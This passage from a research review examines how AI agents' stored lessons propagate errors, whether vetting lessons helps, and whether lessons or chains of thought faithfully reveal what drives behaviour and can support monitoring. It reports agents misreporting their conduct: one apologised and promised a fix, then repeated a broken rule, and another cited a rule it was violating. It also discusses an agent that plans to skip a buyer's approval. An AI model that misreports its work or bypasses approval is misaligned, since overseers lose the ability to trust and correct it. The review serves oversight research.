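Wang and colleagues divide the risk into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the records used to write a new lesson include a run in which the agent had a harmful lesson in its prompt. Let α be the chance that the new lesson is then harmful too, and η the chance that the memory accepts it. The probability that one round of lesson-writing completes the whole chain is

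$$\Pr(\text{exposed, harmful and stored}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

If the three are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their product is 0.12. The product can be positive when errors aren't increasing, or even when the old lesson didn't cause the new one, because the model might write harmful lessons half the time whatever it reads.

Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of stored lessons to look for signs of this process. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where they retrieved it than on those where they didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than lessons without one, by as much as 55 percentage points.

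Wang and colleagues rightly warn that this analysis isn't causal. Agents retrieve lessons by similarity, so a lesson about a hard type of task will mostly be retrieved for hard tasks and look harmful even if it helps. Its descendants come from similar tasks and will look harmful for the same reason. The analysis also never checks whether a lesson and its descendant contain the same mistake in their text. They also say their groups are too small to judge the uncertainty.

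In a run of 200 puzzles, Zhang and colleagues let a model learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, hoping it would discard bad lessons. Instead, it wrote two lessons about straightening the strokes of letter-like shapes, a rule that none of the puzzles used. They traced the idea to a line of code that kept appearing in the failed attempts. So a model can turn a repeated mistake into a general lesson, although there's no sign here that an earlier lesson caused the mistake.

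A direct test would be to plant a false lesson, let the agent work for a while, delete the lesson, and count how often the same falsehood returns. Testers would then compare that count with how often the falsehood appears in agents that never had the lesson.

### Lessons that the agent uses once

To help agents repeat fewer errors, Wang and colleagues propose storing records of past runs but not the lessons drawn from them. Before each task, their agent retrieves similar runs. It can use them as they are or have a model write temporary advice from them, in the form of action patterns, an overall strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task, the program deletes the advice and stores only the new run and its outcome.

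The program chooses among these four options, or modes, by their results on similar tasks. For mode μ, it computes

$$\text{score}(\mu) = \hat{r}(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

where *r̂* is the mode's average past reward, less a small charge for the extra call to a model. *N* is the number of past tasks consulted, and *n*<sub>μ</sub> is how many of them used this mode. The second term favours modes with little record, and *c* sets how strongly.

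Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of 50 training tasks and tested the agents on separate tasks after each round, with the memory frozen. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks (ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld), the final success rate was 53.5% with stored trajectories, 49.0% with stored lessons, 49.3% with both, and 59.9% with temporary lessons.

Agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* generally did better with a memory than without one, despite the paper's title. The success rate without memory averaged 40.6%, and agents with stored lessons outperformed those without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But adding lessons to a memory that already held trajectories lowered success in seven of the nine.

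The better results from temporary lessons don't show that stored lessons reproduce errors, either. A model writes a temporary lesson for the current task, so it should fit better than a general lesson stored earlier. The agent can also skip the temporary lesson when past runs alone have worked well.

A more focused comparison varied only whether the program discarded the advice or stored it for later tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

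| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the stored advice was better every time, and the 28-point difference for Llama on ALFWorld is far larger than the variation between its three runs. The advice clearly affected these agents. It may have led them to repeat errors or to apply old lessons to tasks they didn't suit, or it may have taken up prompt space that trajectories would otherwise have filled. Only the first is error reproduction, and the last doesn't require the agent to act on the advice.

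### Checking lessons before storage

Another approach is to keep storing lessons but check them first, which means lowering η in the formula above. Wang and colleagues tried this on WebShop, with GPT-5.5 deciding which new lessons Qwen3-Coder-Next could keep. Success with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the agent that normally used temporary lessons a fixed set of approved ones, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

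Because the set never changed, the 12-point fall can't have come from its errors being copied into new stored lessons. The approved lessons did harm in some other way, perhaps because they were correct in general but wrong for the task at hand. But with only 100 test tasks and no estimate of uncertainty, either change could be due to chance.

*Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* puts more emphasis on who checks an agent's work, and warns against leaving that to the agent itself. In one of its examples, an agent has to change a flight booking and keeps trying to pay with a travel certificate, which the airline doesn't accept for changes. Each step looks sensible to the agent, so it may record the attempt as a success and store the method for next time.

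The paper's remedy is Execute-Distill-Verify, in which several agents built on different models attempt the task and then vote on lessons proposed by a separate agent. Lessons approved unanimously enter a shared memory, those with partial approval enter the private memory of the agents concerned, and the program discards the rest.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), apparently a later account of the same method, describes a simpler rule. Two reviewers judge one to three candidates, and the program stores only those that both approve.

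Requiring unanimous approval helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 30% of false lessons. If their errors are independent, both approve only 9%, but if they make the same errors, both approve 30%. The rule also keeps 36% of good lessons out of memory if each reviewer independently approves 80% of them.

The reviewers judge each lesson without trying it out, by comparing it with the recorded trajectories, which may be wrong. *Beyond Self-Reflection* acknowledges that even unanimous approval doesn't guarantee correctness. The reviewers' prompt also puts previously stored lessons in the same field as the task's official rules, so a mistake in an old lesson could influence the decision on a new lesson that repeats it.

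*Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* reports that the method consistently beat strong baselines on three benchmarks: τ²-bench (simulated customer service), Mind2Web (tasks on websites), and MMTB (use of software tools). However, the system could have done better even with unchecked lessons, because it also learns which model is best at each kind of task and assigns new tasks accordingly. Isolating the effect of checking would require running the same system with and without the vote.

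The paired examples in the later paper are better evidence that agents act on their lessons. In the flight task, an agent without memory tried to pay with the certificate, while one with a retrieved lesson used a gift card. In a translation task, the agent without memory entered the names of the languages and got an error, while the agent with memory entered the codes "en" and "ru", as its lesson recommended. A few chosen examples can't show how often agents follow their lessons in this way.

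A check before storage also can't catch a lesson that becomes false later, as the certificate lesson would if the airline changed its policy. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that whether a memory needs checking depends on what the agent is about to do with it. An agent that relies on an outdated tip about a search box loses a step or two, and checking the tip might take longer, but an agent that relies on an outdated belief that a booking is refundable could lose the user's money. On this view, a check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does next.

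## Whether stored lessons can be read as a record of what drives behaviour

Some researchers hope that people could read an agent's stored lessons to learn why it behaves as it does. Shinn and colleagues list "a more explicit and interpretable form of episodic memory" among Reflexion's advantages. They later contrast written reflections with ordinary reinforcement learning, whose results are hard to interpret. If an agent uses a tool in ways too complicated for people to follow, they suggest, its reflections "could be monitored to ensure proper intent before using the tool". They report no experiment on either claim.

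There are good reasons to read stored lessons as a record of what drives behaviour. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* compares the places where an agent can keep what it has learned. Experience spread across a model's weights is hard to locate and harder to delete. A model's internal activations are difficult to inspect or to edit one fact at a time. Text in an external store avoids both problems, because a developer can read a single record, revise it and keep the old version. The program also pastes the record into the prompt, so the reader knows exactly which words the model received and doesn't have to infer the lesson from the agent's behaviour.

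But knowing what the model received is different from knowing what it did with it.

### Three questions about one lesson

Reading a lesson as a record of what drives behaviour involves three questions, and the studies answer them differently.

1. Does the lesson correctly describe the past failure? Often it doesn't, as when the agent in the mug task blamed its search order after overlooking a lamp.
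2. Does its presence predict the later action? Sometimes: GPT-5.4 carried out misplaced puzzle advice step by step, but scrambling ReasoningBank's lessons barely changed how often its agents succeeded.
3. Does deleting it remove the behaviour? Not reliably, since a deleted mistake can return by way of the runs it influenced.

Each of these questions has to be answered separately. The mug reflection, for example, was a good guide to the agent's next move but would have misled someone who wanted to know why the first attempt failed.

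Shinn and colleagues' proposal to monitor intent depends mainly on whether the agent acts on its stored lessons. Even a false diagnosis could be useful to a monitor if the agent was going to act on it.

### What remains after a deletion

Suppose an agent that buys office supplies has had the lesson "check stock before ordering" in its memory for a month, and a developer then deletes the lesson. During that month, the agent also stored dozens of successful runs, most of which include a stock check, and the program still retrieves them as examples. Some of the runs may even repeat the lesson, for instance where the agent wrote "my notes advise checking stock first", and a search of the lesson store won't find these copies.

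A newer lesson may also restate the deleted one in different words. And if developers train the model on its own runs, as in RetroAgent, the behaviour may end up in the weights, where there is no record to delete.

Stock checks may also continue after the deletion because the agent would have checked anyway. To tell these explanations apart, the developer has to vary the stored runs as well as the lesson. The table gives invented rates of stock checking, in percent.

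| Stored runs in the prompt | With the lesson | Lesson deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded without the lesson | 70 | 50 |
| Recorded while the lesson was in use | 80 | 75 |

In the second row, deleting the lesson lowers the rate by only 5 points because the remaining examples, which came from runs influenced by the lesson, preserve most of its effect. Agents that had neither the lesson nor such examples checked stock only 50% of the time. A developer who looked only at the 5-point drop would wrongly conclude that the lesson had hardly mattered. For the comparison between rows to be fair, both sets of runs should come from the same tasks, since an agent might also check stock more often when its examples involve scarce items.

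### Research on chains of thought

Researchers began asking a similar question earlier about chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, rather than only giving a plausible explanation.

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes or replacing the words with filler, then checking whether the final answer changed. How much the chain mattered varied considerably between tasks. It mattered most on two sets of reasoning questions, possibly because the models struggled to answer those questions without writing out their working. Zhao and colleagues later applied a similar filler test to lessons.

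Another method plants a hint to the answer in the question and checks whether a model that uses the hint admits it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Jia and Mu's summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

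*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes answers that the hint test has marked as unfaithful and replaces their chains with three dots. If the answer then changes, the chain contributed to it. The same problem applies to searching an agent's reasoning for references to its memory. An agent can follow a lesson without mentioning it, so the search will miss some lessons that had an effect.

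### How far models follow an altered step

Jia and Mu's own 2026 experiment also alters the text. They took a model's correct answers that had at least three steps, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, in percent.

| Questions | Answered correctly before the change | Changed step led to a wrong answer |
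|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The model nearly always reached the right answer on easy questions despite the false step, but it was much more likely to answer hard ones incorrectly. A Llama model showed the same pattern, while a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was less likely to be misled overall.

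Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they can explain to the difficulty of the task and only 0.8% to the kind of change they made, but other figures in their paper suggest that the kind of change can matter a good deal. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, while altered wording did so at most 24.2% of the time on that set and two similar ones. A wrong number in a sum is a plausible mistake that a model can carry forward, whereas a sudden assertion that the answer is B is easier to ignore. The measured rate at which models follow a false step on hard questions may also be somewhat too high, because human annotators judged that the model had ignored the step in 40% of one group of continuations that a keyword rule had counted as following it.

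These results are more relevant to stored lessons than most research on chains of thought, because the model continues from text it didn't write. Jia and Mu compare this with reading a retrieved document or the output of another agent. If lessons work the same way, a false one may have no effect on tasks the agent finds easy but mislead it on tasks where it struggles. A developer who tested a lesson only on easy tasks could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores it.

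But the relationship with difficulty isn't settled. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models puzzles that required looking up a chain of made-up facts and writing down each step. They then left the written step alone and changed the model's internal activations at that point, using values from a run in which the step had a different result. With Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed to the one they predicted in 76.9% of cases, with about the same rate for short and long chains. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% for two-step puzzles to 29.7% for six-step ones. So the written steps mattered less on harder puzzles, at least for the weaker model. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found that a model's less certain answers tended to be less faithful to its reasoning.

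Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran the ordinary test, editing the visible text, on the same puzzles. The larger model's answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases, 11 percentage points more often than when they changed the activations. They conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, because a model may reread the edited transcript and adjust to it. Part of the gap could instead come from the limits of their activation method. Even when they used it to replace the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed only 83% of the time.

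Other work from 2026 gives more reason not to rely on a single test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They found that this overlap did not reliably indicate that the concepts drove the answer, and that they could establish this only by removing the concepts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that edit the reasoning text with tests that remove the relevant knowledge from the weights, and finds the two related but asymmetric. Developers have not agreed on a standard set of tests. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness differently, and no leading developer reports results from a comprehensive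 suite.

### Why the effect of a lesson is easier to test

A model writes its chain of thought while solving the problem, so an experimenter who wants to alter the chain has to interrupt the model and insert words it would probably never have written, as Jia and Mu acknowledge about their own edits. A lesson, by contrast, exists before the attempt begins. The program supplies it to the model whether it is true, false or blank, so an altered lesson arrives in the same way as a real one. The experimenter can also reset the environment and run the same task again with different text.

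This also makes Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's warning much weaker for stored lessons. Researchers who edit a chain of thought want to know whether the original text reflected what the model was already computing, and the model's rereading of the edited text interferes with that test. But a lesson is supposed to work by being read, so a change in behaviour caused by reading an edited lesson counts as uptake.

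Editing a stored lesson can show whether it affects the next attempt, but not whether its explanation of the last attempt was right. As evidence of what drove the agent's behaviour, that explanation is no better than a chain of thought. In some ways it is worse, because a model writes it from a transcript after the attempt is over, and that model may not be the one that made the attempt.

To test the diagnosis, an experimenter would have to return to the failed attempt and change the supposed cause. In the mug task, the experimenter would make the agent search for the lamp first and otherwise let it act as before. If it still overlooked lamps that were in front of it, the search order wasn't the problem. The experimenter would need several runs with each search order, because the agent might notice the lamp by chance.

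### What people believed their agents had used

Few developers run experiments like these on their own agents. Instead, they form an impression from the agent's work of whether it followed its memory. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents, and 11 could not tell whether an agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular item. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, which shows only that it can recite the item. When one developer asked an agent why it had broken a rule, it apologised and promised to fix the problem, then did the same thing again.

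Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync to make agents' use of memory more visible. Before each turn, the developer sees which memory items the program will put in the prompt and how the agent expects to use them. As the agent works, it cites the items it claims to be applying. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the work and assesses whether each item shaped it, was irrelevant, had no visible effect or was violated.

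The separate review is there because citations can be wrong. In the paper's example, an agent adding a payment page to an online shop cites a rule that the server must calculate the order total itself. In the same sentence, the agent writes that it is reading the total from the customer's request, which the rule forbids.

In the main experiment, 132 people worked with a coding agent on two web applications. One group used MemoSync, another had an automatic memory, and the third shared a text file of notes with the agent. After each of four sessions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the agent had applied each stored item. GPT-5.6 Sol then examined the finished code and gave its own rating. For the 123 participants whose data allowed the comparison, the average gap between the two ratings was 0.19 with MemoSync, 0.42 with the automatic memory and 0.38 with the text file. Participants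 didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate in any group.

MemoSync clearly brought people's ratings closer to the evaluator's. It's less clear that people learned what the memory had done, because the evaluator judged only whether the code matched the item, not whether the item had influenced the code. For example, a note that an application stores prices in whole cents may have entered memory because the agent had already written the code that way. The code would then match the note even if the agent never read the note. The evaluator also compared the code with the version of the item that the participant wanted, which sometimes differed from the version in memory.

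The size of the gaps is another problem, because the evaluator's ratings were high in every group, averaging at least 4.6 out of 5. If both sets of ratings covered the same items, a participant who gave every item a 5 without looking would have been off by about 0.4 at most on average, which is roughly the gap in the two comparison groups. The MemoSync group's code received even higher ratings, so the same approach would have produced a smaller gap there. Participants in that group had also seen the system's verdicts on each item before they gave their ratings. A better test would include some items that the agent never receives and check whether people can distinguish them from the ones it does.

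### An audit of "check stock before ordering"

Returning to the agent that buys office supplies, a developer could find out whether its lesson affects its behaviour by running it under four conditions:

- with the lesson, "check stock before ordering"
- with the opposite advice, "order without checking stock"
- with unrelated text of equal length, such as advice on naming files
- with no text in the lesson's place

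Each condition gets 100 runs on the same 100 orders, and the memory holds no past runs through which the lesson could influence the agent. Before starting, the developer defines a stock check, for example as opening the item's availability page before submitting the order. The results below are invented.

| Text in the prompt | Runs with a stock check, of 100 |
|---|---|
| The lesson | 70 |
| The opposite advice | 30 |
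| Unrelated text | 50 |
| Nothing | 46 |

The developer counts stock checks instead of successful orders because most checks don't change the outcome. If 95% of items are in stock, an agent that checks 20 percentage points more often will avoid only about one more failed order in every 100, which is too small a difference for an experiment of this size to detect.

The comparison that isolates the lesson's content is between the lesson and the unrelated text, 70% against 50%. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

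$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 7 to 33 points, so the lesson very probably has an effect, though its size is uncertain. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with reasonable reliability would take nearly 400 runs in each condition. Running ten orders ten times each would be less informative than running 100 different orders, because runs on the same order tend to turn out alike.

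The opposite advice shows whether the agent responds to what the lesson recommends or only to its subject. It lowered the rate to 30%, so the recommendation matters. If it had raised the rate to 70% as well, the most likely explanation would be that any mention of stock prompts the agent to check. The 4-point difference between unrelated text and no text could easily be due to chance.

Even this clear result gives little information about any single run. The agent checked stock in 50 of the 100 runs with unrelated text. If the lesson never discourages a check, it caused only about 20 of the 70 checks in the runs that included it. Someone who sees the agent check stock in one of those runs and concludes that the lesson caused it will usually be wrong.

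*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a similar but less demanding test. It gives the model the decision that a lesson came from again, this time with the lesson in the prompt, and measures how far the probabilities of the next action shift. It also checks the direction of the shift. In the paper's example, an agent has a dirty plate that belongs in the sink, and a lesson that made it throw the plate in the bin could cause just as large a shift as one that sent it to the sink. The method therefore keeps only lessons that move the agent towards the right action. The audit includes the opposite advice for the same reason.

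This kind of replay tests the lesson in the situation that suits it best. In other situations, the lesson may have no effect, or may affect behaviour when it shouldn't. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) therefore also tests lessons on tasks near the edge of where they should apply and on tasks the agent could already do. Some lessons were both useful and harmful. The stock lesson could be one of them if the agent also started checking stock before ordering a download.

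When nobody can rerun the agent, its logs still provide evidence, though weaker. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) gives rules for deciding whether a past run that an agent opened affected what it did next. The run counts as used if the agent writes that it took information from the run, or if it acts on information that only the run could have supplied. Information already available in the task, the system prompt or the agent's other notes doesn't count. By this standard, a log could show that an agent used a lesson containing the address of the availability page, but would rarely show that it used "check stock before ordering", which it could have thought of by itself. The first criterion also relies on the agent's own account, which can be wrong, as the payment example shows.

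### From a lesson to an aim

Monitoring for "proper intent" also requires inferring, from a lesson's effect on behaviour, an aim that the agent continues to pursue. If the stock lesson passes the audit, it would be natural to say that this agent now aims to avoid ordering unavailable items.

Neither the text of the lesson nor the audit shows that an aim drives the agent's behaviour. An aim would lead to different actions in different circumstances, and the audit tested only one action. If the shop removed its availability page, an agent that aimed to avoid failed orders might write to the supplier, while an agent that was only following the lesson might go ahead and order. The lesson is also compatible with several aims, such as sparing the buyer a delay or avoiding a failing score. To distinguish between these, the developer could tell the agent that nobody would score its orders and see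 whether it still checked availability.

Whether the aim continues depends partly on what counts as the agent. If the rate of stock checks falls back to 50% once the lesson and the runs it influenced are gone, the added tendency came from the memory rather than the model. But if the agent is the model together with its memory, the lesson would be a fair guide to what it will keep doing as long as the program retrieves that lesson. That is useful to know about a deployed agent, even if it doesn't show what the model would do with a different memory.

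A more serious limitation is that the store is incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists completeness among the requirements for a faithful explanation, along with soundness and two causal conditions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related finding, that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit important factors from their reasoning. A store of lessons will omit a great deal, because it holds only what a model wrote down after particular tasks, and tendencies from training may never appear in it. In the invented audit, the agent checked stock in 46 of 100 runs with an empty memory. A tendency that a monitor would want to know about, such as placing orders without the buyer's approval, could also be missing from the store.

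So a worrying lesson is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If an agent writes that it will skip the buyer's approval next time to save steps, the developer should treat this as a warning, since the program is about to put that sentence in the agent's next prompt. Removing the sentence is easy, and an audit can show whether it would have affected the agent's behaviour. If the store contains no such sentence, the developer knows only that the agent hasn't written one, and would still need to check its runs for orders that nobody approved.
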